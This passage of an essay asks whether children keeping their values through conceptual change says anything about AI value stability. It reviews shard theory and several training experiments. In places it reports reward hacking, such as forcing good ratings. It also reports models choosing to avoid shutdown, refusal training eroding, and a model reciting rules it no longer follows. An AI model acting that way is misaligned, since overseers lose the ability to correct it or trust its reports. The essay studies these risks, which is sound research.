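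Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected in 2022 that shard theory gives genes too small a role. He cited a 2015 review of twin studies covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. On average, genetic differences accounted for 49 per cent of the variation between people, and the shared family environment typically had a negligible effect. His list of heritable traits includes political views, religious belief, concern for justice and vegetarianism. The influence of genes on many traits also grows with age. Miller argued that it should decline as experience accumulates if genes only set up a few rewards at birth. In one study he cites, genes explained more of the variation in children's prosocial behaviour as they grew from two to seven, and the shared family environment explained less.

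That result bears on whether values survive, because children change many of their concepts between the ages of two and seven. If parents were repeatedly restoring their children's kindness during those years, one might expect the effect of the family to remain large. However, this study also measures differences between children, so it can't detect the effect of lessons that all families teach.

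Miller's evidence weakens shard theory less than he suggests. A child who inherits a stronger response to smiles will get more reward from pleasing people, and may therefore learn to value friendship more. Her values would then be heritable, although she learned all of them. A drive that every child has to the same degree would produce no heritable differences, so low heritability wouldn't show that a value is learned. Byrnes accepts both that the cortex learns from scratch and that personality is strongly heritable, and these claims are consistent.

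Miller also argued that evolution doesn't need to read the design of a finished brain, since genes build spines and eyes without doing so. But a spine develops in the same place in everybody, and Pope, Turner and Byrnes point out that a learned concept may not. Heritability doesn't explain how a gene could influence feelings about such a concept. Miller makes a stronger point when he cites evidence that genes affect the structure of the whole cortex, so learning may start from a less random state than either account assumes.

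### Whether AI training supplies a drive

If innate drives rebuild a child's values each time her concepts change, the survival of those values may reveal little about AI systems, which have no hypothalamus. Byrnes expects future AI that works like a brain to have some innate drives, such as curiosity, because it would not learn well without them. He doesn't expect it to have social drives unless researchers learn how those drives work in people and persuade developers to include them. Developers could just as easily give it a drive to increase a company's bank balance.

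The same argument applies to correction by adults. *endogenous alignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that reward and punishment work on children because children already have instincts that make them respond to such teaching. On this view, AI developers could copy everything parents do and still get a different result.

One reply is that training rewards play the same role as the steering system, since both are separate from the concepts the learner acquires. A program that scores a language model's answers responds to the text, much as the girl's drives respond to the dog's whimpering, and both can keep working when the learner's concepts change. If developers kept rewarding kindness while a model acquired new concepts, they might rebuild its kindness in terms of those concepts.

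Byrnes doubts that this would produce the same kind of value. He distinguishes rewards that depend only on visible behaviour from rewards that also depend on what the learner is thinking. He imagines a powerful being offering him deals that would hurt distant aliens he could never meet. No one would punish him for accepting, but he would feel bad whenever he thought about the aliens, because his compassion responds to his own thoughts. An AI system that loses reward only when somebody notices the harm would have no such reason to refuse.

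Byrnes's 2025 essay describes a dilemma for anyone who trains AI with rewards. He separates learning facts, such as the name of a capital city, from learning to want things. If an AI system keeps learning what to want from its reward, it will eventually exploit mistakes in the reward, perhaps by forcing people to give it good ratings. If developers let it keep learning facts but stop it from learning what to want, its wants can still drift, because they depend on concepts that keep changing.

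Suppose developers make an AI system want human flourishing. It may later encounter possibilities that fit some of its associations with flourishing but not others. Byrnes thinks that a person in this position would keep consulting her social instincts until she knew how she felt. The AI system might choose almost at random, or avoid doing anything unfamiliar. Or it might replace its concept of flourishing with new ones that it has no desire to pursue, which would be an ontological crisis.

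Byrnes argues that people may underestimate this danger because "flourishing" is partly another word for "good". When we ask whether some strange future would count as flourishing, we consult our own feelings about it, so the concept seems to apply reliably to new cases. This resembles retrospective labelling, since whatever we end up approving of will seem to be what the word meant all along. Byrnes himself mentions the cynical view that adults who call themselves older and wiser are just approving of whatever they have become.

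Byrnes offers no solution in the essay. In July 2026 he added that pausing some kinds of learning is less central to human kindness than he had thought. He now puts more weight on the social drives themselves. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he explores them as a starting point for aligning AI that resembles people.

### Culture and innate drives

In the comments on the 2025 essay, one reader argued that morality depends less on innate drives than Byrnes thinks. For most of history, almost nobody objected to slavery, though people saw slaves suffer every day. Today few people object to eating meat. The reader thought that more general forms of compassion came from culture and explicit reasoning, and only later became strong feelings. A language model can learn the same ideas from text. The reader said that Claude Opus, Anthropic's large model at the time, could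 already reason in detail about unfamiliar moral situations, and that they preferred its morality to that of a randomly chosen person.

Byrnes agreed that current language models are basically fine, mainly because they are trained on human writing, but he worried about later systems. He expects developers to rely increasingly on reward, which would reduce the influence of human writing, and eventually to replace language models with systems that don't imitate people. Many researchers disagree with him about the replacement of language models. The Asterisk essay notes that if large language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, his model of the brain may have little to offer AI safety.

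On culture, Byrnes replied that people adopt the values around them because innate drives make them want to, especially when they admire the people who hold those values. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he describes one such drive, which he calls Approval Reward. It makes a person feel good when someone paying attention to her seems pleased, and bad when that person seems upset. A child with this drive would want to learn her parents' rules, so relearning and innate drives would work together. He also argued that every moral movement draws on some innate motive, such as compassion or spite.

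These two views are closer than they seem. Innate compassion can be necessary for the campaign against slavery without explaining why the campaign came so late. Part of what changed was people's idea of whom compassion was for, which they learned from others. If so, innate drives limit which values a person can acquire under a new concept but don't determine which ones she will have. The children who gave up meat probably had similar drives to those who kept eating it.

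Another reader worried that at least 1 to 5 per cent of people, and perhaps more, would keep accepting Byrnes's deals to hurt distant aliens. This reader thought that police and dependence on other people explain more good behaviour than compassion does. Byrnes accepted this, and said that he uses human kindness as an existence proof, without claiming that it is common. The existence proof shows that a brain with the right drives can produce a kind person, but not that the drives alone would keep her kind as her concepts change.

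The other reply to the argument about missing drives is that learning systems in general may be able to cope with new concepts. Pope has argued along these lines. If he is right, the girl's love for her dog would have survived without a steering system to rebuild it, and a language model could keep its values in the same way. The adults who kept their moral judgments after brain injuries are some evidence for this, and so are phobias that outlast any reason for them. But these people had innate drives when they acquired the judgments and fears, and still had them afterwards. Studies of children have the same limitation, since every child has innate drives.

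## The argument from children to AI systems

Innate drives are one of several possible reasons why children's values last, and how much children can tell us about AI depends on which reason is right. Different writers have supplied different parts of the argument, and the parts fit together like this:

1. Between infancy and adolescence, children's ontologies change deeply.
2. Children's values survive those changes.
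3. The values survive because of a general feature of learning, and not because of something found only in children or their surroundings.
4. AI systems that learn from data share that feature.
5. So the values of AI systems can survive changes of ontology too.

The conclusion is only that this can happen. Whether it usually will is a different question, and it needs a different kind of evidence.

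### The same value and the same concept

The evidence that children's concepts change deeply is strongest for number and for weight and density. It is more disputed for minds and naughtiness, and it has mostly collapsed for object permanence. The evidence that their values survive these changes is strongest for helping, which begins before children understand false beliefs and stays about level between four and nine. It is weakest for concern about the animals people eat.

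The argument requires cases in which a value survives a change in a concept it depends on. Helping somebody pick up marbles doesn't depend on knowing that steel is denser than wood, so it is unsurprising that a child still does it after she learns about density. When the value does depend on the concept, it is harder to say what survived. For example, a girl who wants everybody to have "the same" number of sweets means something more exact by it once she can count. The clear cases of survival therefore tend to be those in which the value doesn't depend on the concept that changed.

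One could avoid this difficulty by defining values as whatever survives changes of ontology. A commenter suggested that this might be the right definition in a discussion of a post by Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. Ngo had argued that some values are hard to keep once a person understands what they are about. For example, someone who disapproves of betting may come to see that every decision under uncertainty is a kind of bet, and then has nothing in particular left to disapprove of. The commenter replied that no real value is lost in such cases. A woman who prizes her faith in God and then stops believing may have valued the faith itself, in which case she will refuse to give it up. She may have valued something that came with it, such as a sense of purpose, which she can now pursue directly. Or she may have valued having a true picture of the world and sincerely thought that God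 was in it. The commenter compared her to a boy who looks forward to a cake and finds that his mother was too busy to bake it. He is disappointed, but he likes cake as much as before.

If a child's values are defined as whatever the child still cares about after their concepts change, then those values survive by definition, and watching children adds nothing. The premise that children's values survive is informative only if researchers identify a value before the change, using a test it could later fail.

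### A mechanism that has to exist

Turner and Pope argued in 2022 that if some values survive changes in a person's concepts, people must contain a mechanism that preserves them, and that alignment researchers should look for it. A researcher who invents a scheme for keeping an AI system's goals stable may spend years on something that can't work, whereas the human mechanism would be guaranteed to exist.

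If children's values last, something makes them last, but it needn't be learning itself. It could be the adults who keep correcting the child, or innate drives that rebuild the value each time the child's concepts change. Neither would support the claim that learning in general preserves values, and a developer who wanted the same result would have to supply a counterpart to the adults or the drives as well as the learning. It is also possible that people merely give the old name to whatever is left. In that case, there may be no mechanism that preserves values, only one that makes people feel their values were preserved.

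In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment, Pope gave a further reason for studying people. He thinks the best way to give an AI system human values is to have it form them by the same underlying process as people do. He compared this to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the image more exactly than a second painter could, but it misses whatever the camera doesn't record, such as the texture of the brushwork or the smell of the paint. Someone who doesn't know which features matter is better off repeating the process that made the original. The interviewer objected that a camera gives much finer control over what it does record. Pope replied that the comparison fails there, because the camera would have to stand for some way of building an intelligent system other than deep learning, and no such method works yet.

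If he is right, a developer could copy people's ability to cope with new concepts without understanding it. But a developer who copies only part of the process might leave out the part that mattered. The painting comparison therefore supports including drives and upbringing as much as it supports including the learning rule.

### Many ontologies at once

In the discussion that followed the 2022 post, Pope doubted that evolution did anything special to help people through changes of ontology. He expected many kinds of learning process to make values robust to such changes, because a learner always has several ontologies and uses different ones in different situations. Its values therefore have to work across several ontologies long before it meets a strange new one.

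The girl's affection for her little brother shows how this might happen. At three she already deals with him as something heavy that sits on her lap, as somebody who wants her toys, and as one of the people who must get a biscuit. Her affection has to work with all of these descriptions, because he can need her whichever one she is using. When she learns at ten that his body is made of cells, she gains one more description, but she will rarely use it when he is crying. Pope makes the same point about adults, who hardly ever think of other people as piles of atoms because doing so is usually pointless.

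This fits the evidence that adults keep childish ideas of life and death alongside newer ones. But it supports one premise while weakening the first, because a value that can stay with the old ontology hasn't been through the deep change that the first premise describes.

The participants in Pope's discussion found most of this uncontroversial. One agreed that additional concepts needn't disturb values that rest on older ones, but pointed out that people do sometimes go through what looks like an ontological crisis. This participant suspected that the goals people are most aware of are often expressed in everyday concepts and are only means to something else, and that new concepts can dislodge these goals. On this view, a person recovers by working out which of her goals were more fundamental.

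The argument's weak point is the claim that many kinds of learner will end up this way. Pope concludes that people learn the skill, since they differ so much in how they handle abstractions. Those differences would show that the skill isn't innate, but not that every learner picks it up. His account also depends on the old descriptions remaining useful. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay that argues against the idea that a very intelligent system could keep any goal, explains why they might not. Its example is a system whose only goal is to make paperclips. To keep that goal while it masters physics, the system must go on translating between the physics and a rough human notion of bent wire. At human scale the translation takes almost no computation. A system that plans in terms of fundamental physics would have to do it constantly, and a rival that doesn't have to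 may do better. People find it pointless to think of one another as atoms partly because they can't calculate anything useful that way, but a much more powerful system might be able to.

### Whether AI systems learn as children do

Pope told AXRP that he is comfortable describing human learning as basically reducing prediction errors, together with reward signals. In his view, the brain gets most of its abilities by learning to predict its sensory input, and a modest amount of reward directs those abilities. A language model similarly gets most of its abilities from predicting text, and a little reinforcement directs them. He sees the similarity between successful AI systems and the brain as evidence that they work the same way.

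The conclusion depends heavily on which comparison people choose. Many pessimists compare AI training with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception, so on that comparison human history shows a goal failing to carry over. Pope (2023) objects in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that evolution works too differently from AI training. The animals of one generation perform many billions of learning steps between them, but what they learn is lost when they die, and breeding then slightly shifts the balance of traits in the next generation. A language model keeps what it learns from one training step to the next, as a child does. Pope's reasoning makes childhood a better comparison than evolution, but it doesn't show that the comparison is close.

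A child acquires concepts and values together, whereas a language model learns most of its concepts before developers shape its behavior. Pope himself said it would be absurd for a person's reward circuits to switch on only after childhood. He welcomed *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* because its method, which he described as essentially reinforcement throughout pretraining, brought a model's training closer to a child's.

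The difference in order might make a model's values either more fragile or less. On Pope's account, a child's values are robust because they formed while she was using several incomplete ontologies. A model's values don't form this way if developers shape its conduct at the end of training, so its kindness might attach only to the kinds of description in the post-training examples. On the other hand, the training text describes dogs as pets, as a species, as patients and as meat, so the model may already have a concept that connects all of these when post-training begins. A value attached to the whole concept would then have fewer conceptual changes to withstand. It would resemble a value that somebody acquired as an adult, so studies of children would be a poor comparison and studies of adults a somewhat better one.

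The order is also less clear than the names of the stages suggest. Pope distinguishes between how values affect people's judgment of plans and how they affect which plans people think of. People asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building think of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion that throws her body clear. A model that has learned to predict human writing will tend to produce the same kind of plan before anyone rewards it for doing so. In this sense, it acquires some of its values along with its concepts, as a child does. But it also acquires the values of everyone else who wrote the text, including people whose plans nobody would want it to follow.

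### Where the new concepts lead

Children also differ from AI systems in how large a change in concepts they face. The blog post *What's a good ontology?* (srconstantin, 2015) suggests that a learner builds each ontology on the one before, and that babies probably start with a few simple perceptual concepts. On srconstantin's reading of de Blanc, a small change of ontology should leave a goal's structure almost unchanged. De Blanc's corridor, which grew from four places to five, is an example. Armstrong told Filan that small changes are trivial to handle, but that it is really not clear what to do about extreme ones.

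Children's concepts change many times, sometimes greatly, but they always change into concepts that other people already have. A ten-year-old has adults who can correct her, customs such as burying a pet, and a language with words for caring about things under the new description. An AI system that came to describe the world in terms no person uses would have none of these. Armstrong connects the danger with the "left turn", the alignment researcher Nate Soares's name for the point at which abilities become much easier to extend to new situations than values are.

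The history of science is a better guide here than childhood, because nobody already had the concepts that people were moving toward. *Science-informed normativity* (2022), by Ngo, recalls that people once explained disease by spirits and curses, then by miasmas, or bad air, and now by bacteria. They went on caring about the sick throughout, but the people who cared were different at each stage. In the discussion of another post by Ngo, a commenter argued that medieval people never moved their concern from human beings with immortal souls to human beings made of atoms, and that a group with a different concept of a human being replaced them and kept the name. In childhood one person goes through the whole change, and in the history of science the resulting concepts are new, but neither case has both features, as an AI system's might.

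Adults are also the ones who judge that children's values survive, and they already hold the later concepts. The four-year-old who thought Jack was naughty for breaking the mirror has no say in whether the eight-year-old who excuses him still holds her values. In the same discussion, a commenter pointed out that devout people often can't imagine themselves without God and wouldn't agree that a later, unbelieving self had kept their values. The commenter who had compared God to the missing cake was not persuaded, arguing that religions teach people to feel that way and that many who leave deny the loss afterwards. But like the adults, those who deny the loss are judging after they have changed.

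Ngo's *Science-informed normativity* tries to find a standard that avoids this. It considers whether people who reformulate their values in a better ontology, in any reasonable way, end up closer together or further apart. If an egoist who cares only about his own pleasure becomes convinced that being the same person over time is a matter of degree, he will start to give some weight to people who are partly him, and so move a little towards someone who cares about everyone's pleasure. But two people who both refuse to coerce others might both come to think of themselves as made up of parts that want different things. If one then decides that bullying oneself with guilt is also coercion and the other doesn't, they have moved apart, even though both have been reasonable.

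The standard depends on what counts as reasonable. Ngo accepts that people judge this with the concepts they have at the time, so the judgment can shift as those concepts do. He is more hopeful that ideas of rationality will converge than that moral values will. If even reasonable people diverge, "the value survived" has no single meaning for the cases in between, in children or in machines.

Developers can save a copy of a model before it learns the new concepts and have that copy score the later model's decisions, a check that is impossible with children. The old copy could catch a plain reversal, such as cruelty to something it would have protected, but it would be little use on decisions that make sense only with concepts it never learned.

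### Values that a learner tidies up

Most of the argument treats a change of ontology as the danger and asks whether values survive it. Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes a way for values to change even when the terms they are stated in survive. A learner comes to treat its earlier values as examples or special cases of a simpler and broader one. Ngo compares this to the way physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. The learner has to balance simplicity against preserving its existing values, which Ngo calls conservatism. A child who wants to win games may grow up to want large-scale achievements, and someone who dislikes several kinds of harm to nature may become an environmentalist.

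Those examples sound like values maturing. Ngo warns against complacency with the example of a person who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only for its effects, and begins to lie whenever lying is useful. She still knows what a lie is, so de Blanc's problem never arose. Ngo thinks that shard theory, Turner and Pope's account of values as many separate influences on decisions, overlooks the possibility that these influences combine in a way that leaves some of them with almost no power. An AI system that valued both human morality and cooperation with other AI systems might merge these values into benevolence towards agents in general, and people might not notice until it had to choose between the two.

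A commenter on the post doubted that a learner would do this without some further push. If a person cares about three things, and discovers one simple principle that would generate all three, she has no reason to start caring about the principle instead. She might use it as a shortcut. The commenter put this in mathematical form. Let *u* be a value defined over detailed states of the world, and let *e* be a summary that could stand for any of several detailed states *s*. The value of the summary is then the average value of those states, weighted by how likely each is given the summary:

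*u*′(*e*) = E[*u*(*s*) | *e*]

This is the same operation as de Blanc's translation when his map gives probabilities instead of a single old state. Suppose a woman who loves Alice and Bob comes to run a country. She will try to improve the economy, but only because Alice and Bob are more likely to be happy in a prosperous country. On this view, people who drift from loving their friends to serving an abstraction have forgotten why they adopted it as a shortcut, and a better-designed mind wouldn't forget.

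Ngo replied that finding the broader concept often changes the narrower ones. Before Darwin, people had a muddled idea, mixed up with their theology, that living things were well fitted to their surroundings. Afterwards they saw that this idea had never been well defined. Someone with two conflicting moral rules may likewise have no answer about which takes priority, or about what counts as lying, until she finds a principle behind them. If she kept her old values exactly as they were, she would keep those gaps too. The commenter answered that if someone wants one particular gear in a machine to turn once a minute, learning what the whole machine is for doesn't change that wish.

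Both examples are sound, and they differ in the way Johnson and Carey distinguished enrichment from conceptual change. The person who learns what the machine does adds to her knowledge of the gear without changing her concept of it, whereas Darwin's readers had to give up a concept. The formula therefore protects values through enrichment, but it works through conceptual change only if the learner can still say how likely each old state is given the new description, which de Blanc found hard to do.

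Ngo calls his account speculative, and he doesn't think AI systems must be worse than people in this respect. AI systems may tidy their values less than people do, because brains are short of space and data and so gain more from simplicity. Each step of training also changes a network only slightly, and the layers nearest the input may be hard to alter, which could protect values stored there. He also describes the opposite process, in which a broad value narrows, as when people start out wanting to do good in general and end up devoted to one cause. Similarly, a system that valued resources might end up valuing only money if it was then trained where money was the only resource.

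### How easily people keep their goals

The disagreement came up again in the comments on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*. One commenter was surprised that anyone thought it was hard to keep goals when one's ontology changes, since people do it "super easily". Physics students don't usually change their taste in art or stop having sex after an introductory course on quantum mechanics. Another commenter said that it depends on the change, and that starting or ceasing to believe in an all-powerful creator can certainly alter a person's goals. On this view, the more intelligent a mind becomes, the more changes of ontology it will go through, and some of them will alter its goals.

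The first commenter insisted that quantum mechanics is a big change, since it replaces a single history of the world with many that differ in how much they count. That makes the example stronger as a change of beliefs, but it is weaker as a test of values because students still use the everyday ontology, not quantum mechanics, when they choose a picture for the wall, as Pope would predict.

The essay's author raised a different objection, asking whether a college course makes anybody vastly more intelligent. The commenter thought this conceded the argument. If students keep their goals when their ontology changes, and would lose them only after an enormous gain in intelligence, then the gain causes the loss and the change in ontology is a side effect. The two accounts call for different experiments, since only one predicts trouble from new concepts at a fixed level of ability.

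Children are a more useful case here than physics students, though nobody in the exchange mentioned them. Between the ages of two and twelve, a child gets far better at reasoning and rebuilds many concepts, so any value that lasts through those years has survived both changes. If a value is lost, though, either change could be the cause. The improvement in reasoning is also modest compared with the one the author has in mind, and it ends at adult intelligence.

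The essay uses human beings as weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. An inherited urge to explore the next valley has become a wish to map the faint radiation left over from the early universe, and a wish for status has led people to build rockets and to ruin their lives over chess. The author argues that as intelligence grows, goals generalise rather than staying literal. This is a claim about evolution and culture, so Pope's objection to evolutionary comparisons applies to it. But Ngo's example of a child who liked to win at games suggests that the same could happen within one life. Optimists and pessimists will still disagree about whether the urge to explore survived in astronomers, because it can be described as curiosity or as an interest in valleys.

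### From "can" to "usually will"

A child who kept a value through a conceptual change shows only that this is possible for a child with a human brain and human drives, raised among adults who already had the new concept. Extending the argument to AI systems requires showing that the conditions they lack weren't needed, and no study of children has removed any of those conditions.

Turner and Pope's recommendation that researchers look for a useful mechanism in people needs little more than a fair chance that one exists, and it doesn't matter much if the mechanism fails in one person in five. But somebody deciding whether to rely on an AI system needs to know how often it fails. If a value has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each major change of concepts, and the changes are independent, its chance of surviving twenty of them is only about 36 per cent (0.95 to the power of 20). At 99 per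 cent for each change, it is about 82 per cent. Studies of children can't distinguish these rates, because a dozen children in an age group will often all keep a value that one in twenty would lose.

The consequences of a failure differ too. When a child becomes callous at twelve, her classmates don't become callous with her, and her parents and teachers are stronger than she is. Developers run many copies of the same model, so a value lost in training is missing from every copy. But developers can also train a model repeatedly from different starting points, change its concepts on purpose and count how often a value survives, which nobody could do with children.

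## Training experiments on whether a language model keeps early values

Several groups have instilled a value in a language model at a known stage, continued training the model and measured how much of the value was left, which nobody could do with a child. But testing the claim about children also requires a change in the concept that the value depends on. A model can learn a great deal without such a change, just as a girl can learn about poodles and collies without changing her concept of a dog.

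### Values set in post-training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families through post-training. At intervals they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. Another model, GPT-4o, classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. Bhatia and colleagues define a model's value on a topic, *v*, as its average probability of taking each stance, and the drift between two stages as *v*(later) − *v*(earlier).

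In the first stage, the models trained on example answers. One set came from real conversations with an older chatbot and was mostly neutral on these topics. Training on it made the smallest Llama model 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer about immigration, a level the model reached within the first tenth of the stage. Training the same model on a second, mostly supportive set made it 15 points more likely to support immigration and hardly more neutral. The people who compiled these sets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions about immigration.

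The models next trained on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues report that this changed the models' stances little, although their results include a 27-point rise in support on climate change. They point out that the two answers in a pair usually take the same stance and differ in style. When they made pairs with opposite stances, the outcome depended on the training method. A method called DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points when the better answers were supportive. Another, PPO, left it almost unchanged, probably because PPO penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. Weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts. A stance that lasts because of this penalty is more like a child's kindness under constant correction than a value the child keeps without it.

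The training changed what the models said about immigration, but there is no sign that it changed their concept of immigration. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five post-training procedures and repeats each with different random starting conditions, which few of these studies do. But it doesn't score the models before post-training, so it can't show whether an earlier value lasted.

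### Values instilled in pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, began earlier and trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well. The researchers gave each model thousands of questions with two options, one of them harmful but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown. The first model chose the harmful option 45 per cent of the time and the second 9 per cent. On 1,503 questions about subjects the invented documents had not covered, the figures were 40 and 6 per cent, so the second model had not simply memorised answers.

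Both models then went through the same post-training. Afterwards, with a standing instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the harmful option 34 per cent of the time and the well-behaved model 9 per cent. A third model, trained on documents about AI systems behaving badly, chose the harmful option 51 per cent of the time before post-training but less often than the ordinary model afterwards. The post-training included about 150,000 examples of safe conduct, so it worked against the third model's bad disposition and reinforced the well-behaved model's good one. The well-behaved model could therefore have relearned some of its good behaviour during post-training rather than kept it.

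This is the experiment most like childhood in one way, because the documents ran all through pretraining, while the model was forming most of its concepts. But like parents who never stop telling a child to be kind, the documents never stopped, so the experiment can't show whether the value would last unaided while concepts formed. Testing that would require stopping the documents early. Adding them only in the last 1 per cent of training worked nearly as well (15.2 per cent harmful choices after post-training, against 13.2 per cent when they ran throughout). *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varies the starting point instead. When text was generated in the usual way, models whose safety lessons began after 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining behaved most safely after later, unrelated training.

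Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) based their method in *Safety Pretraining* on child-rearing. Children first hear about violence and injustice at home or in a classroom, where an adult explains them, so the researchers rewrote harmful web pages to explain the harm. They also added dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request, and moral lessons in the style of educational websites. All their models had 1.7 billion weights and received post-training that included refusals, after which nearly all of them refused harmful requests. The researchers then trained the models briefly on school mathematics problems and tested them again.

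| Pretraining text | Complied with harmful requests after the mathematics |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus less safe text rewritten to explain the harm | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags on harmful passages | About 8% |

The models behaved almost identically after post-training, but a little further training on school mathematics made them very different. The ordinary model lost much of its refusal training, though nobody had taught it to comply with harmful requests. The model pretrained only on the safest text did even worse, which the researchers attributed to its never having seen harmful material. Only the models also pretrained on rewritten pages explaining the harm did better than the ordinary one. They kept more of their refusal training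 without a reminder, as persistence predicts. But school mathematics doesn't change a model's concept of harm, so the result shows only that refusal training can persist through an unrelated task.

### Models that return to earlier behaviour

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) may explain why late training is fragile. The researchers saved copies of several Llama models at three points while the models trained on example answers. Then they trained earlier copies to imitate later ones, and later copies to imitate earlier ones. Training back toward an earlier copy was easier in all 27 comparisons, as measured by the training error, though in one the errors were nearly equal, at 0.1719 and 0.1721.

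Another experiment trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models trained on the most good examples behaved best at first but deteriorated fastest when trained on the bad ones. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

Ji and colleagues compare the datasets a model has learned from to springs joined end to end. They propose that when the model is trained further, the size of each dataset multiplied by how far the model moves away from it is roughly the same for every dataset. Pretraining text is vastly larger than the set of post-training examples, so the model moves much farther from the examples. On this theory, a value that runs through most of the pretraining text should be hard to remove, and one that developers add afterwards should weaken first.

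The researchers easily brought back the old behaviour, but they did so by teaching it, so the experiments don't show that it had survived unchanged. In a child, this would look like relearning something in very few lessons. A dataset's effect also depends on more than its size. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, a small set of documents at the very end of pretraining did almost as well as ten times as many spread throughout.

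### Compassion for animals

In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) ran the experiment closest in subject to the studies of children and animals. They started with a Llama model with eight billion weights that had trained on 3,000 invented texts about compassion for animals. Training a model on documents the developers add between the main pretraining and post-training is called midtraining. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which describes the method, notes that what a model learns last may be especially prominent in its memory.

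Seawell and colleagues then trained one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness and another on 5,000 programming examples. A separate model scored all three models' answers to questions about animals. Some questions were controls, where a low score suggests a general loss of ability.

| Later training | Compassion score | Control questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 56% |
| General helpfulness | 35.7% | 22% |
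| Programming | 65.2% | 78% |

In one question, a farmer asks for help with wild horses that are ruining his pasture. The model with helpfulness training recommended culling and fencing and estimated the cost per head, and its answer scored 0. The model with programming training also suggested culling, but it mentioned the ethical problem, fertility control and rehoming, and its answer scored 100.

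Both models presumably have the same concept of a horse, but one stopped mentioning that horses matter, as a teenager might when she starts a job on a farm. Seawell and colleagues think the value may be suppressed rather than destroyed, but they didn't test whether a reminder would restore it. The scores on the control questions suggest that the helpfulness examples also made the model worse in general. All three copies were trained on the compassion texts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the original 60.2 per cent came from those texts.

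The result for animals held up when the researchers repeated the test and when they ran it in other languages. The result for general moral reasoning is less reliable. Programming training beat helpfulness training by 25.5 points on 67 English questions in one run, but by only 2.8 points on the English questions in another.

### Rules the model recites but does not follow

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, used much more early training to instil a value. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading crews to voyages. Some clerks follow a charter that gives each voyage to the qualified crew that has had the least work that year, whatever it charges. Others hire the cheapest crews. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of documents about the charter.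 They then trained it on 8,192 examples of assignments in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest, so the examples fitted both motives.

In test cases where the two motives conflict, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. A copy that had instead read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. Early documents can therefore determine which of two goals a model learns from examples that fit both, as in Armstrong's case of the smile and the word "happy".

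Then they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with cases in which the clerk hired the cheaper crew against the charter. Adherence to the charter fell from 90 to 13 per cent. The opposite replacement cut the other model's preference for profit from 92 to 46 per cent. Fewer than 100,000 tokens had outweighed 190 million, which is hard to reconcile with an account based on dataset size.

The model that had abandoned the charter could still explain it, and said about as often as before that it preferred following rules to making a profit. In a related experiment, a different model trained by reward sometimes quoted the charter word for word while reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some rules or was ignoring them. Either way, asking the model about its values would have given the wrong answer, as asking the children at the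 Boston museum about sharing did.

Baines and colleagues mostly ran each version of the experiment once, in a simple invented setting, and companies may have better methods. They also cite work at Anthropic in which the effects of such documents lasted through training by reward, and work at OpenAI in which those effects tended to disappear.

### Whether the concepts changed

None of these studies measured whether later training changed the concept the value was about, and in most of them such a change would be surprising. The clerk still considers the same crews, prices and charter, and only its choice among them is different. These experiments test whether a value survives other lessons, which is necessary for surviving a conceptual change but much less demanding.

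Training aimed at conduct may also change other things, though. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained models on first-person replies to various situations and found that they then chose the belief behind those replies more often. Emotionally neutral replies to the same situations didn't have this effect. A shift in belief is a smaller change than a new concept, but it shows that researchers have to test for changes beyond conduct.

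Of the four explanations for a child's lasting value, persistence gets some support from those of Maini and colleagues' models that had read explanations of harm. Relearning remains possible wherever post-training repeated the early lesson. Re-derivation would need a counterpart to an innate drive, such as a scoring program that stays the same throughout, and none of these studies varied one. Retrospective labelling closely resembles the case of the clerk that gave up its charter and still claimed to prefer it.

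### An experiment that would match the child case

In an experiment that matches the children's case, a model would first learn a value attached to a concept. Later training would break up the concept without mentioning the value, and the model would then be tested on both the concept and the value. Baines and colleagues' method of inventing a world would suit this experiment.

Suppose the early documents describe an island whose people divide everything into stirrers, which move by themselves, and still things. AI wardens protect the stirrers. Half of the models read that the wardens do this because stirrers can be hurt, and the other half read that they do it because movement is sacred. Later documents teach all the models a new natural history, in which some stirrers are empty seed cases blown by the wind and some still things are animals that grow on rocks and feel pain. These documents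 never say what anyone should protect.

The researchers would first have to show that the concept had changed. A model should be able to predict what happens when someone cuts an unfamiliar rock animal, and should stop relying on the old division even when nobody asks about it. Otherwise it may have kept both the old and new concepts, as many adults do with ideas of death. The researchers would then put the wardens in situations where protecting something costs money, and record what they choose.

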